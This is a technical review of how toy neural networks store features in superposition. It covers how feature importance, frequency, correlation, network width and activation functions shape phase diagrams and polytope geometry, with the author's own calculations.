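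The gradual spread, in which the most important features are the last to pair up, thus follows from the schedule, and the experimenters could have stretched or compressed it at will. The objection is right about this result. But the importances don't determine which of the sharing features are paired with each other, because the loss from a set of pairs is p²/6 times the sum of all the importances involved, however the features are matched.

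### Where the shared region comes from

With the same data and schedule, removing the ReLU shrinks the tent to the line r = 1. If the diagrams merely restated the importances, the same importances should produce the same regions in any network trained on them. In one dimension, the lowest loss a linear network can reach while representing two features equally is (1 + r)/2 times the variance of a feature. Keeping only the more important feature gives a loss of r or 1 times the variance, whichever is smaller. This is lower than the loss from sharing except at r = 1, where the two are equal (own arithmetic).

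Elhage and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the loss according to how many features are on. When only feature i is on, the interference it causes in feature j costs

I_j ReLU(W_j·W_i x_i + b_j)²

If the two vectors point in opposite directions and the bias is not positive, the expression inside the ReLU is never above zero, so the interference adds no loss, however large I_j is. The pair's remaining loss is proportional to p², while dropping a feature gives a loss roughly proportional to p. For any importances above zero, sharing therefore gives a lower loss once the features are rare enough. The importance schedule determines how rare they have to be, but it can't remove the shared region in the ReLU network or create one in the linear network. The capacity theory of Scherlis and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion for a different loss.

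The ReLU has this role only because the loss is a squared error. *Alternative Models of Superposition*, another blog post, explains that a squared error penalizes negative outputs wherever the right answer is zero, and that the ReLU filters them out. A loss that depended only on which output was largest would not require this filter. In two dimensions, any number of unit vectors with different directions would make the correct output largest when a single feature is on, because each vector's dot product with itself is 1 and with any other is less than 1 (own arithmetic). The shared region therefore comes from the squared error and the ReLU together. The experimenters chose both, but neither contains a ranking of features.

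A penalty on large weights changes the diagram again. *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. It varies λ from 0 to 0.1 and the second feature's importance from 0 to 5. As λ rises, the shared region shrinks, because a pair of features needs two large weights and a single feature needs only one. When λ is high and the features are rare, the network represents neither feature, which does not happen in the 2022 diagram.

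The penalty also makes the absolute size of the importances matter, whereas without it doubling every importance changes nothing. Among the post's fixed arrangements, keeping a feature of importance I lowers the error by Ip/3 and adds λ to the penalty, so a feature on its own is worth keeping only if p is above 3λ/I. Doubling every importance halves that threshold (own arithmetic). If the weights can also shrink part of the way, the threshold is 3λ/(2I) instead. With the penalty, the ratio r, the only importance in the original diagram, is no longer enough to predict the outcome.

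### What training adds

None of these calculations shows that gradient descent reaches the minimum. If it always did, the loss would determine what the trained network does, and the objection would be much stronger. Some of the 2022 results seem to fit that description partly because the experimenters left out worse runs. In the two-feature diagram, they discarded the worst of ten networks at each point. For the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, they fitted each network several times and kept the fit with the lowest loss. For the small networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, they trained 1,000 networks for each setting and drew the best one.

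Keeping only the best network in a thousand is a sensible way to find out what the loss favors, and Elhage and colleagues describe it openly. But it also discards the runs in which training reaches a different solution. The resulting diagram is close to a numerical solution of the minimization problem, so its agreement with the algebra is weak evidence about a typical run.

Other experiments show how far from the optimal solution a typical training run can end. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* trained networks with equal importances and enough dimensions for every feature, so sharing dimensions would not reduce the loss. At high sparsity, features still appeared to share dimensions after a short training run, but not after a longer one. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* trained small networks on tasks such as computing absolute values, where the best solution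 gives each neuron a single feature and has zero loss. Under many training settings, the networks got stuck at a low but non-zero loss. Wider networks reached zero loss, but their neurons still mixed features.

In these cases the loss stayed the same, but its simplest minimum did not determine the outcome. Hardly any property of the trained weights stays the same whatever the network does. Predicting the weights requires knowing the importances, the activation function, the penalty and the length of training.

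### Whether a consequence counts as an assumption

The remaining disagreement is about results that can be derived, such as the boundary at p = 4r/(2 + 5r). A defender of the diagrams can reply that a consequence of assumptions is not an assumption, and that people learn from a proof even though the axioms already determine the theorem. When McGrath's solution revealed a region where both vectors point the same way, Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realized this could happen without correlated features, although it followed from the loss they had written down.

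The reply is sound as a defense of the diagrams' mathematics, but a derivation from assumed importances can't be evidence that real features differ in importance, or that any particular feature ranks high.

The two sides can agree to test this by giving every feature the same importance and seeing what remains. This removes the ranking by importance by definition, but Guo and colleagues find that narrow networks still drop some features when all features are alike. Differences in sparsity can also produce a ranking. Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, kept the importances equal, varied the sparsity from feature to feature, and found that the networks dropped the least sparse features. The 2022 importance schedules could determine the ranking on their own only because Elhage and colleagues had made all features equally frequent.

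## The case that frequency and width can replace assigned importance

A network can drop features even when nobody has ranked them by importance. In their 2022 polytope experiments, Elhage and colleagues gave all 400 features the same importance and sparsity, yet some ended up with zero capacity. Elhage and colleagues were mainly interested in the shapes that the remaining features formed. In September 2026, Guo and colleagues studied the split between dropped and remaining features, in networks large enough to analyze statistically.

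### Identical features in networks of different widths

Guo and colleagues trained the 2022 network on 10,000 features, with an average of 50 active per input (p = 0.005). All features had equal importance and frequency, and active values were drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. Only the width m varied between runs. Every feature vector started with length 1 and a random direction, and each training step used fresh data.

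In narrow networks, the features separated into two groups during training. The vectors in one group kept lengths of order 1, while those in the other shrank to nearly zero, and the biases split the same way. As the width increased, the first group grew until it contained all 10,000 features, and their vectors had nearly equal lengths. Guo and colleagues call these two situations partial and full representation, and they call the smallest width that gives full representation the critical width, m*.

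Partial representation still involves superposition, because the models represented more than m features at every width. Extending training from 30,000 to 50,000 steps changed nothing, so the partial representation was not due to too little training.

### Deriving the critical width

The critical width follows from comparing the loss from dropping a feature with the loss from keeping it.

If a feature's values lie between 0 and 2, dropping it and guessing its average leaves an error of 4p/3 − p², or about 4p/3 when p is small. The network's width doesn't affect this error.

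If the model keeps the feature, other active features interfere with its readout. When many unit vectors are spread evenly through m dimensions, the average squared dot product between two of them is about 1/m. If E features are active on an average input, the interference on one readout behaves like random noise with variance 4E/(3m).

The feature is off on nearly all inputs, and on those inputs any positive noise becomes an error. To block the noise, the network lowers the bias to about √(2 log(n/E)) standard deviations below zero, where log is the natural logarithm. This is 3.3 standard deviations for the run with 50 active features (own arithmetic). The lower bias also distorts the readout when the feature is on. A longer vector can correct part of this distortion, and the rest gives a loss per feature of about

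(2/3) · p · (E/m) · log(n/E)

Both losses are proportional to p, but only the second falls as the network gets wider. They are equal at m = ½ E log(n/E).

The critical width is twice as large, because each feature that the network keeps also adds noise to the readouts of all the others. If the network keeps a fraction f of the features, the formulas of Guo and colleagues reduce to

L / L_drop = 1 − f + f² · m*/(2m), with m* = E log(n/E)

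where L_drop is the loss from dropping everything (own arithmetic). The factor in front of E log(n/E) is exactly 1 for values spread uniformly from zero upwards, and differs for other distributions. Below m*, the loss is lowest at f = m/m*. At half the critical width, for example, the network does best to keep half the features.

For 10,000 features with 50 active, this gives m* ≈ 265 (own arithmetic). Guo and colleagues treat trained networks of width 350 and above as fully representing the features, so the simple formula's estimate is somewhat low. The formula assumes that E is large and n is far larger. Their full numerical calculation matches the trained networks more closely. When they varied E, dividing the width by E log(n/E) brought the transition points together.

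The formula wrongly predicts that a wider spread of the active values raises the critical width. In the experiments, a wider spread lowered it, as the numerical calculation predicts.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* provides a rough check of the formula in a smaller experiment, which trained a network with 160 equally important features, 20 dimensions and 99% sparsity. The formula gives a critical width of about 7, so all the features should fit (own arithmetic), and the network did keep all 160. The paper describes the result as a possible third regime because each feature's dimensionality was only 0.08. But its printed dimensionality formula omits scaling the feature's own vector to unit length. Restoring that step gives 0.11, close to the 0.125 that each feature would get if the 20 dimensions were divided equally (own arithmetic), so the result looks like ordinary full representation.

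The expression E log(n/E) also appears in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for the toy model's readout. With evenly spread vectors chosen in advance, a suitable bias recovers which features are active, with high probability, as long as the expected number of active features is at most of order m/log n. This result concerns whether recovery is possible, and involves no training or importances. A trained network stops dropping features at about the same scale, which suggests that the boundary comes from the geometry and the ReLU.

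Unequal importances don't remove this boundary. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) assigned the i-th feature an importance proportional to 1/i, trained toy networks in 48 configurations, and found a critical width beyond which the loss from dropped features vanished. Its formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with that loss but missed its size by 94% on average.

### The loss on each side

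Far below the critical width, almost all of the loss comes from dropped features. It is close to 4E/(3n) per feature, so doubling the number of active features doubles it, while a slightly wider network hardly lowers it. Far above the critical width, all of the loss comes from interference, and it is about

(2/3) · E² / (nm) · log(n/E)

Doubling the number of active features then roughly quadruples the loss, and doubling the width halves it. Guo and colleagues found both patterns in trained networks.

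Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, had already derived the same two scalings for identical features, apart from logarithmic factors. They left the weights untied and trained networks with up to 8,192 features. As the networks grew, the features became statistically alike. In one network with 512 features, each feature's connection to its own output had a strength of 1.29 ± 0.01. They then built a matrix by hand with the same statistics, whose pattern resembles a Persian rug, and its loss matched that of the trained networks.

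The two papers disagree about narrow networks. Cowsik and colleagues describe a solution that treats all features alike at every width. In networks with only 128 features, they saw large differences between features when both p and the ratio of width to features were small, but they attributed these to the networks' small size. Guo and colleagues found a clear split with 10,000 features. The set-ups differ in whether the weights are tied, among other things, so it is unclear why the results differ.

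### Why this transition is continuous

Elhage and colleagues call their transition first-order, a physics term for an abrupt change such as ice melting. Here the term refers to the jump in the slope of the lowest loss where the loss curves of two arrangements cross.

Guo and colleagues instead vary the width and track f, the fraction of features that the network represents. With 10,000 features, f can take thousands of values between 0 and 1. The value of f that minimizes the loss rises gradually to 1 as the network gets wider, then stays there.

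In the simplified formula, the lowest loss is 1 − m/(2m*) times L_drop below m* and m*/(2m) times L_drop above it. At m = m*, both factors equal one half and have the same slope, −1/(2m*), so only the curvature jumps (this report's own calculation). In physics this would be a second-order transition. Guo and colleagues add that even this transition is strictly sharp only in the limit of infinitely many features.

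The two descriptions are compatible because a single feature can jump while the curve for the whole network stays smooth. In the large network, an individual feature still has either a substantial vector or almost none, with little in between. When one feature out of 10,000 changes groups, the fraction of features with substantial vectors moves by 0.0001, whereas in a two-feature network it moves by one half.

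### Frequency as a ranking

When features are identical, nothing favors representing one over another. Guo and colleagues next kept the importances equal but made some features more common than others. They set the probability of feature i proportional to i^(−ε), so a larger ε makes the frequencies more unequal, and adjusted the constant of proportionality to keep E fixed.

With E = 10 and ε = 0.2, the most common feature was active about six times as often as the rarest (my calculation). Narrow networks were more likely to represent the more common features, and as width increased, the rare features were the last to be represented. Frequency thus produced a ranking like the one Elhage and colleagues got by assigning importances.

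Common features also got a larger share of the dimensions. They had less interference, so they needed less filtering, and their vectors were slightly shorter and their biases less negative. Greater inequality raised the critical width but lowered the loss.

Liu, Liu and Gore had used frequencies in this way a year earlier, in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). They removed the importance weights from the toy model, gave the features power-law frequencies, and treated a feature's rank in frequency as its rank in importance. The features their networks dropped were mostly the rarest, and the loss was close to 4/3 times the summed probabilities of the dropped features. The sum of the dropped importances has the same role in the linear network with equal frequencies. The number of features dropped depended strongly on weight decay, which shrinks weights at every training step.

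The division between represented and dropped features disappears when their frequencies are too unequal. Guo and colleagues found a clear transition only for ε up to about 1. At ε = 2, vector lengths declined smoothly from common to rare features, with no gap between the two groups. Liu and colleagues measured an exponent close to 1 for the tokens of natural language, near the edge of that range.

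### Where frequency and importance differ

Dropping a feature with importance I_i and frequency p_i adds I_i (p_i/3 − p_i²/4) to the loss when values lie between 0 and 1. For rare features this is about I_i p_i/3, so halving a feature's frequency reduces the added loss by about as much as halving its importance does.

The interference is different. If two features with importances I₁ and I₂ and probabilities p₁ and p₂ form an antipodal pair, the loss is

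(I₁ + I₂) p₁p₂ / 6

Lowering feature 2's importance, I₂, reduces the weight on errors in that feature but doesn't change how often it disturbs feature 1. Lowering its frequency, p₂, makes the disturbance rarer for both features.

Suppose both features start with importance 1 and probability 0.5. If feature 2 becomes ten times less important, dropping it gives a loss of 0.010 and sharing gives 0.046, so the network should drop it. If it becomes ten times rarer instead, dropping it gives a loss of 0.016 and sharing gives 0.008, so the network should keep it (own arithmetic). With equal importances, sharing has a lower loss than dropping feature 2 whenever p₁ is below 1 − 3p₂/4, a condition that is easier to meet when feature 2 is rarer.

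In the approximation of Guo and colleagues, the loss from dropping feature i and the loss from keeping it are both roughly proportional to p_i, so this shared factor doesn't explain why frequency ranks features in large networks. But if each feature has its own bias, the loss from keeping it also includes a factor of log(1/p_i), because a rarer feature is off more often and needs a more negative bias to block the noise. In the run with ε = 0.2, this factor is 7.1 for the rarest feature and 5.3 for the most common one (own arithmetic). A sixfold difference in frequency therefore changes the loss from keeping a feature, relative to the loss from dropping it, by about a third. Frequency can rank the features, but a sixfold difference in importance would separate them much more strongly.

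### When the most frequent features are dropped

Jain's equal-importance networks show the opposite ranking, since they dropped the most frequent features. Jain had not expected this ranking and had no explanation for it. Jain's November 2024 forum post covers networks with five features and two dimensions, in four combinations of importance and sparsity, with eight random seeds for each. At equal importance, the features the networks kept nearly always shared dimensions.

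As an explanation, the commenter mgfcatherall argued that frequent features take up too much room, because the space needed for two of them might hold five rare ones with little interference. Another reader, Jake Ward, suggested that the network can predict a feature with the bias alone if the feature is present on nearly every input. Jain replied that if the bias were responsible, the effect should also have appeared in the runs with unequal importances.

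The loss from dropping a feature, p/3 − p²/4, is a test of Ward's idea. It rises until p = 2/3, where it is 1/9, and then falls. At p = 1 it is 1/12, the same as at p = 1/3 (own arithmetic). So Ward is partly right, since beyond p = 2/3 dropping a more frequent feature adds less loss. But the bias can predict only that the feature is on, not its value, which still varies between 0 and 1. Dropping a feature that is always on adds a loss of 0.083, while dropping one with p = 0.1 adds only 0.031. If the bias were the whole explanation, the network should drop the rare one.

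The loss also depends on interference between the stored features. Suppose five equally important features are active with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the network drops one and stores the other four as two antipodal pairs. The table gives the loss for each choice of dropped feature, with the remaining four paired in the best way. The last column repeats the calculation with every probability divided by ten (own arithmetic).

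| Probability of the dropped feature | Cost of dropping it | Interference among the other four | Total | Total at a tenth of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.171 | 0.029 |
| 0.7 | 0.111 | 0.080 | 0.191 | 0.023 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.100 | 0.204 | 0.017 |
| 0.3 | 0.078 | 0.147 | 0.224 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.207 | 0.238 | 0.005 |

With the higher probabilities, dropping the most frequent feature gives the lowest total, even though omitting it adds three times as much error as omitting the rarest one. If kept, it would interfere with its partner on nine out of ten inputs where the partner is active. With the lower probabilities, two features are seldom active together, so interference hardly matters and the network should drop the rarest feature. The commenter mgfcatherall's explanation therefore works only when features are frequent enough to be active together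 often.

This also reconciles Jain's result with the others. In Elhage and colleagues' pentagon test, where p was only 0.05, the network dropped the fifth feature once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the other four. In Guo and colleagues' run with ε = 0.2, even the most common feature was active on only about one input in 200. Jain's post doesn't list the probabilities of its five features, so we can only conjecture that they were high. Repeating Jain's experiment with much rarer features would test this, since the ranking should then reverse.

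Jain's objection about the other runs can also be answered. In one run, the most frequent features were also the most important, so dropping them would have greatly increased the loss. In another, they were the least important, so dropping them would not have seemed unusual.

### What decides between identical features

When all features have the same importance and frequency, the loss depends on how many features the network drops, not on which ones. Guo and colleagues repeated several settings with ten random seeds, and the fraction of features represented varied too little to show in their plots. The number of dropped features is therefore predictable, but only the random starting vectors and random training data can determine which ones are dropped.

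A network will therefore drop features even when they are all equally important if it is too narrow for the number of active features. Predicting which features it drops requires some difference between them, such as importance or frequency. If they differ in frequency, the network may drop either the rarer or the more frequent ones first, depending on how often the features are active together.

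## Whether the polytopes depend on identical features

In their 2022 polytope experiments, Elhage and colleagues used 400 independent features of equal importance and sparsity, a case they call uniform superposition. The features that shared the network's 30 dimensions formed several kinds of regular shapes.

The pattern first appeared in an average, the number of hidden dimensions per represented feature. This number fell as features became rarer, because the network represented more of them, but it levelled off at 1 and then at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsities. Plotting each feature's capacity separately revealed clusters at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, with the dropped features at 0.

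### The shapes behind the fractions

Each fraction belongs to a particular shape, with the feature vectors as its corners. In a triangle, for example, three unit vectors lie at 120 degrees to each other, so each pair has a dot product of −1/2. The capacity of each feature is therefore

1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3

The other values can be found more quickly using a result that Ivanov and colleagues prove: if unit vectors are spread evenly, favoring no direction of the space they span, the capacity of each is the number of dimensions divided by the number of vectors. The last column of the table lists the sum of the squares of one feature's positive dot products with the others (own arithmetic).

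| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each | Squared positive overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.19 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 0.26 |

The square antiprism is a cube with its top face turned by 45 degrees. The corners of an ordinary cube have the same capacity, 3/8, because the cube also has eight corners in three dimensions, but the networks formed the antiprism. Capacity can't explain why, because it ignores the sign of a dot product, and in a network with a ReLU only positive overlap is harmful. The squared positive overlap is 0.33 for a corner of the cube and 0.26 for a corner of the antiprism (own arithmetic).

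### Spreading points on a sphere

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons that repel each other settle on the surface of a sphere. Elhage and colleagues explain the similarity by considering features so rare that almost every input has at most one active.

On such inputs, as the earlier split of the loss showed, the ReLU removes negative interference at no cost, and only positive dot products leave an error. Suppose now that all features are equally important, that a fixed number of them have vectors of length 1 while the rest have length 0, and that the biases are zero. The represented features are then read out perfectly when active, and the only part of the loss that still depends on the arrangement is

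Σ_i≠j ReLU(W_i·W_j)²

Minimizing this sum means spreading points over a sphere, as in the Thomson problem. Electrons in that problem repel each other at any distance, but feature vectors do so only when they are less than 90 degrees apart.

This difference explains much about the shapes. By a standard result in linear algebra, vectors with no positive dot products fall into groups at right angles to each other, and each group has at most one more vector than it has dimensions. Pairs, triangles and tetrahedra are the regular versions of such groups, with two vectors in one dimension, three in two and four in three. If N features span m dimensions with no positive dot products, exactly N − m groups contain an extra vector. N is at most 2m, and only m antipodal pairs at right angles can reach that limit.

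The remaining errors occur when two features in the same group are active together. With unit vectors, no biases and importances of 1, these errors add 0.333p² to the loss for a pair, 0.375p² for a triangle and 0.370p² for a tetrahedron (this report's calculation). Since N and m fix the number of groups, the loss is lowest when every group is a pair.

The two-feature boundary may also explain why the average paused at 1/2. When importances are equal, the boundary is at p = 4/7 for every extra feature up to 2m, so below that value the network should go straight from m features to 2m. One more feature can't fit without positive overlap, which causes errors even when only one feature is active (own arithmetic).

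For the pentagon, these errors add 0.318p to the loss if the biases are zero, which is only slightly better than the roughly 0.333p added by dropping the fifth feature and storing the other four as two pairs. Networks with pentagons reduce these errors with slightly negative biases, and adjust the lengths of their vectors to compensate. With a bias of −0.25 and a squared length of 1.28, the errors on inputs with one active feature fall to about 0.08p (own arithmetic). A pentagon therefore depends on the bias in a way that an antipodal pair doesn't.

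These simple comparisons favor pairs over triangles and tetrahedra, but the trained networks formed all three. The comparisons leave out adjustable lengths and biases, and they assume that training finds the best arrangement.

### Small blocks in a large space

The networks had 30 dimensions, but each shape in the table needs at most three. The larger arrangement splits into the separate subspaces described earlier, called blocks here, and each block holds one small shape. Elhage and colleagues call a shape built this way a "tegum product", a term from geometry.

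The five-point solution of the Thomson problem, for example, is a triangular bipyramid, which has three points around the equator and one at each pole. The equator is a triangle and the poles form an antipodal pair at right angles to it, so the three equatorial features each have a capacity of 2/3 and the two polar features each have 1/2. The trained networks had capacities at those two values instead of at 3/5, which each feature would have if all five had the same capacity. Likewise, a pentagonal bipyramid gives five capacities of 2/5 and two of 1/2, and an octahedron is three antipodal pairs.

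Elhage and colleagues suggest that networks tend to form separate blocks because interference among many features at once could be very harmful. For shapes without positive overlap, the linear-algebra result above already forces the separation. That result doesn't involve feature importance or frequency, so this part of the block structure doesn't require features to be equal in either.

### What equality contributes

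When features are equal, swapping two of them doesn't change the loss. This symmetry favors shapes whose corners are all alike, but it is not enough to produce a regular triangle. Three vectors at angles of 100, 130 and 130 degrees have no positive overlap, like those of a regular triangle, so both shapes do equally well when only one feature is active. The regular triangle does better when two are active, because errors on those inputs add 0.375p² to its loss, compared with 0.392p² for the uneven triangle (own arithmetic). If one feature is more important than the others, its errors count more, and the best angles are no longer equal.

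A symmetric loss also doesn't guarantee that the network treats identical features equally. In a triangular bipyramid, two of the five identical features have less capacity than the other three, and the network drops many other features.

Equal features aren't enough to produce the polytopes. The clearest evidence is the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, in which all the features that share dimensions lie in one large block. With 400 identical features in 30 dimensions and a kurtosis above 3, the best solution gives each feature a capacity of 30/400 = 0.075 (own arithmetic). It drops no features, and the capacities don't form separate clusters at 1/2 or 2/3.

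The quadratic loss can't favor antipodal pairs because it depends on squared dot products. For example, six features in three dimensions can form three antipodal pairs at right angles, or point along the six lines that join opposite corners of an icosahedron. Every feature has a capacity of 1/2 in both arrangements, so the quadratic loss is the same. In the ReLU model, the pairs have no positive overlap, whereas the icosahedral arrangement always has some, whichever end of each line the vectors point to (own arithmetic). So the preference for pairs comes from the ReLU rather than from the features being identical.

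Scherlis and colleagues give another reason for the small blocks, based on the rule that capacity within a block is proportional to squared length. The quadratic model's best lengths already obey this rule, but the ReLU model benefits from keeping the vectors close to length 1 whatever their capacity. In a single block, a feature with capacity 2/3 would need 4/3 the squared length of a feature with capacity 1/2 (own arithmetic). With separate blocks, the network can scale the triangle and the pair independently and give all five vectors the same length.

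Antipodal pairs also persist when features differ in importance. In the networks with 20 features and importances of 0.7^i, the less important features formed pairs although no two had the same importance. Scherlis and colleagues found a large region of capacities near 1/2 in the ReLU model, which also includes cases where one feature's importance differs from the rest. A pair is unusually hard to deform because both its vectors lie on one line, so unequal importance can change their lengths but not the angle between them.

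Spectral theory, which studies matrices through their eigenvalues, supports the same division between blocks and regular corners. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 networks with 1,024 features of equal importance and sparsity, and found that the total capacity was close to m throughout. They proved that features must fall into separate blocks when capacity is fully used, and the proof doesn't assume that the features are alike. The corners of a block may have different lengths, and so different capacities. When the features were very sparse, the total fell slightly short of m, and a few features spread over more than one block.

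The theory explains less about how such arrangements arise when features differ. Ivanov and colleagues show that the regular shapes are stationary under gradient descent, but only for features of equal sparsity. For unequal sparsity, they report in a one-sentence appendix with a set of plots that capacity was still proportional to squared length. This fits the block theorem, but it doesn't show which shapes appear or how much inequality they can withstand.

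### Making one feature rarer

Elhage and colleagues tested whether the pentagon depends on identical features. They trained networks with five equally important features in two dimensions, at a feature probability of 0.05, and then made one feature more or less frequent than the other four.

At first the pentagon only stretched. When the odd feature became more frequent, the other four vectors moved away from it, and when it became rarer, they moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement changed abruptly. The odd feature's vector went to zero, and the other four formed two antipodal pairs.

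The change occurs where the loss curves of the pentagon and the two-pair arrangement cross. Suppose the network stores four features as two pairs and drops the fifth. With all five probabilities at 0.05, the loss is 0.0177, of which 0.0160 comes from the dropped feature. If the fifth feature's probability falls to 0.02, this arrangement's loss falls to 0.0082 (own arithmetic). The pentagon improves less, because its other four features still overlap with their neighbors.

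The pentagon therefore survives only limited inequality between its features. A factor of 2.5 is small compared with the range of word frequencies in a language, but a block needs only a few similar features. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank, the features ranked from 1,000th to 2,500th all lie within a factor of 2.5 of each other (own arithmetic). A network with many features could in principle form nearly regular pentagons from features of similar frequency. The experiment doesn't show whether training groups features this way, because the network had only five.

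Elhage and colleagues conclude that unequal importance deforms polytopes in the same way as unequal sparsity. But the pentagon test varied only sparsity. Lowering a feature's frequency makes it disturb its neighbors less often, and lowering its importance doesn't have that effect.

### Features that occur together

So far the features have been independent. Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks on correlated features, which tend to occur together, as fur, ears and eyes do in pictures. In each of their correlated sets, the features are either all zero or all non-zero on any given input, but the non-zero values are drawn separately. In an anti-correlated set, at most one feature can be active at a time.

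Given two sets of two features in two dimensions, the networks placed the members of each set at right angles for correlated sets and in opposite directions for anti-correlated sets.

The loss from storing two features as an antipodal pair explains both results. If both features have importance 1 and are each active with probability p, this loss is one third of the probability that they are active together. It is p²/3 for independent features and zero for anti-correlated ones. For features that are always active together it is p/3, and dropping one of them would lose less, p/3 − p²/4 (own arithmetic). Correlation can therefore decide which features share a dimension, even when all features have the same importance and frequency.

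The preference for right angles also held in a larger network, with two correlated sets of ten features in ten dimensions. The ten vectors within each set were nearly at right angles, so features shared dimensions only with features in the other set. On inputs that activate only one set, the features hardly interfere.

If there isn't enough room for right angles, correlated features end up side by side. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, the six vectors formed a hexagon when the features were rare, with the members of each pair next to each other. Elhage and colleagues note that six independent features would not form such a hexagon. As the features became more frequent, the pairs merged one after another, at feature probabilities between about 0.05 and 0.25. A merged pair has a single direction that represents the sum of its two features, and the network loses the difference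 between them.

This merging resembles principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most. Elhage and colleagues suggest that merging is an alternative to superposition, and that it becomes more attractive as features become more correlated and less attractive as they become sparser.

### Words in real text

Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and that there was a good chance it was at least partly peculiar to the toy model. They also expected superposition in real networks to be non-uniform, and said they were far from a full theory of non-uniform superposition.

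*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, March 2026) replaces the synthetic features with words. It uses the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing common function words. Each word is a feature, with the value 1 if it occurs anywhere in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs and 0 if it doesn't. This gives about 1.6 million training samples. The network is the 2022 model with a ReLU and tied weights, and the loss is squared error without importance weights. The features' frequencies and correlations both come from the text.

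Prieto and colleagues show that interference can help the network, whereas the standard account treats it as noise that the network has to keep small or filter out. Suppose two words always occur together and share one dimension, with W = [0.71, 0.71]. Each word's readout gets 0.5 from its own value and 0.5 from the other word's, so both readouts are 1 when the words are present and 0 when they are absent. Each word has a capacity of 1/2, the same as in an antipodal pair, but the reconstruction is perfect and needs no ReLU (own arithmetic).

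Words in real text are only partly correlated, so interference helps on some inputs and causes errors on others. Prieto and colleagues found both effects in the same network. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network hardly reconstructed it. In real passages, the network's readout for "Beatles" explained more than half of the word's variance, because related words such as the band members' surnames contributed to the readout. Interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Beatles". When the related words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal.

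They call a feature linearly superposed if it overlaps with others and a decoder without a ReLU can still recover it. In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words met this test, with the threshold set at recovering half of a word's variance. Another 4,073 words needed a decoder with a ReLU. The other 5,405 words are in neither group (own arithmetic), presumably because the network didn't recover them well enough.

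### Circles and clusters instead of polytopes

The resulting geometry looks different from the 2022 geometry. In a network with 200 dimensions, words with related meanings clustered together, so their vectors overlapped positively. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but became clear again when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Storing each word separately and filtering the interference requires a vector of about length 1 for every word. A solution based on the main correlations needs a total squared length of only m, so weight decay favors it by penalizing large weights.

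The vectors for the months formed a circle in calendar order. January appears in the same passages as February and December more often than with August, and the vectors reflected this. A linear decoder explained 98% of the variance of the months, although no two of their vectors were at right angles. Seasonal words lay near the months they occur with, so "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas". Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters, and a circle for the days of the week, in networks trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

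A circle of months is close to a regular polygon, but neighboring months are close together because their positive overlap is useful, whereas the pentagon's corners are spread out to limit positive overlap. In an evenly spaced circle of twelve vectors, neighbors are 30 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.87 (own arithmetic). For rare, independent features, that much overlap would cause large errors.

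Prieto and colleagues also varied the width in a small synthetic version with twelve features whose correlations follow a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network's arrangement of the features reflected the cycle. With six to ten, the network stored them in antipodal pairs, matching features that rarely occur together. With twelve, each feature had its own dimension. Antipodal pairs can therefore form among correlated features too, if the network has enough dimensions.

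In the text networks, different groups of words changed arrangement at different widths. The months moved to right angles while the first ten Roman numerals were still in an ordered arrangement. A phase diagram with one sparsity for all features would not show this difference, which depends on how often the words occur and which other words they occur with.

An orderly shape can also arise for reasons other than superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to tell in which direction one US city lies from another, using pairs drawn from the 1,000 largest cities. No pair of cities occurred together more often than any other, but the network's city vectors still contained a map of the country, because coordinates are useful for the task. A linear readout fitted to some of the cities explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of the rest.

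These results support much of the doubt about regular polytopes, but they don't isolate the cause. Real text differs from the 2022 data in its frequencies, correlations and binary values at once. The plots of word clusters also put similar vectors close together, so they would not reveal antipodal pairs or other small blocks among the 4,073 words that depend on the ReLU. Identical features don't guarantee polytopes even in the toy model, since the vectors in the later networks with 10,000 identical features behaved much like randomly spread ones.

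## How activation, bias and training length move the phase boundaries

Two networks with the same importances and sparsity can have different phase diagrams. The boundaries move when the experimenters change the activation function, remove the bias or penalize large weights, because each alters the loss function. They can also appear to move when training gets stuck or stops early, even though the loss function is the same.

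### Activation functions

Kshitij Sachan, a research intern at Redwood Research, replicated the phase diagrams before publication. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, he reported that the diagrams look quite different depending on the activation function, and that some functions seem to lead to more sharing than others.

The diagrams appeared in a paper by Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, who tested three activation functions, namely squaring, ReLU and GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU). In their own model, the layout hardly changed, but they changed the task along with the activation, so the network always had the right function for the task. In the model of Elhage and colleagues, the task is to return the input whatever the activation, and the boundaries depended more on the set-up.

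They also depended on how many features the network had to fit into its dimensions. The far more important features mentioned earlier shared a dimension with another feature when there were six features in three dimensions, but not when there were six in five. This is likely because six features fit in five dimensions with only one antipodal pair, which the network can form from two unimportant features. Fitting all six in three dimensions takes three pairs, so even the most important feature gets a partner.

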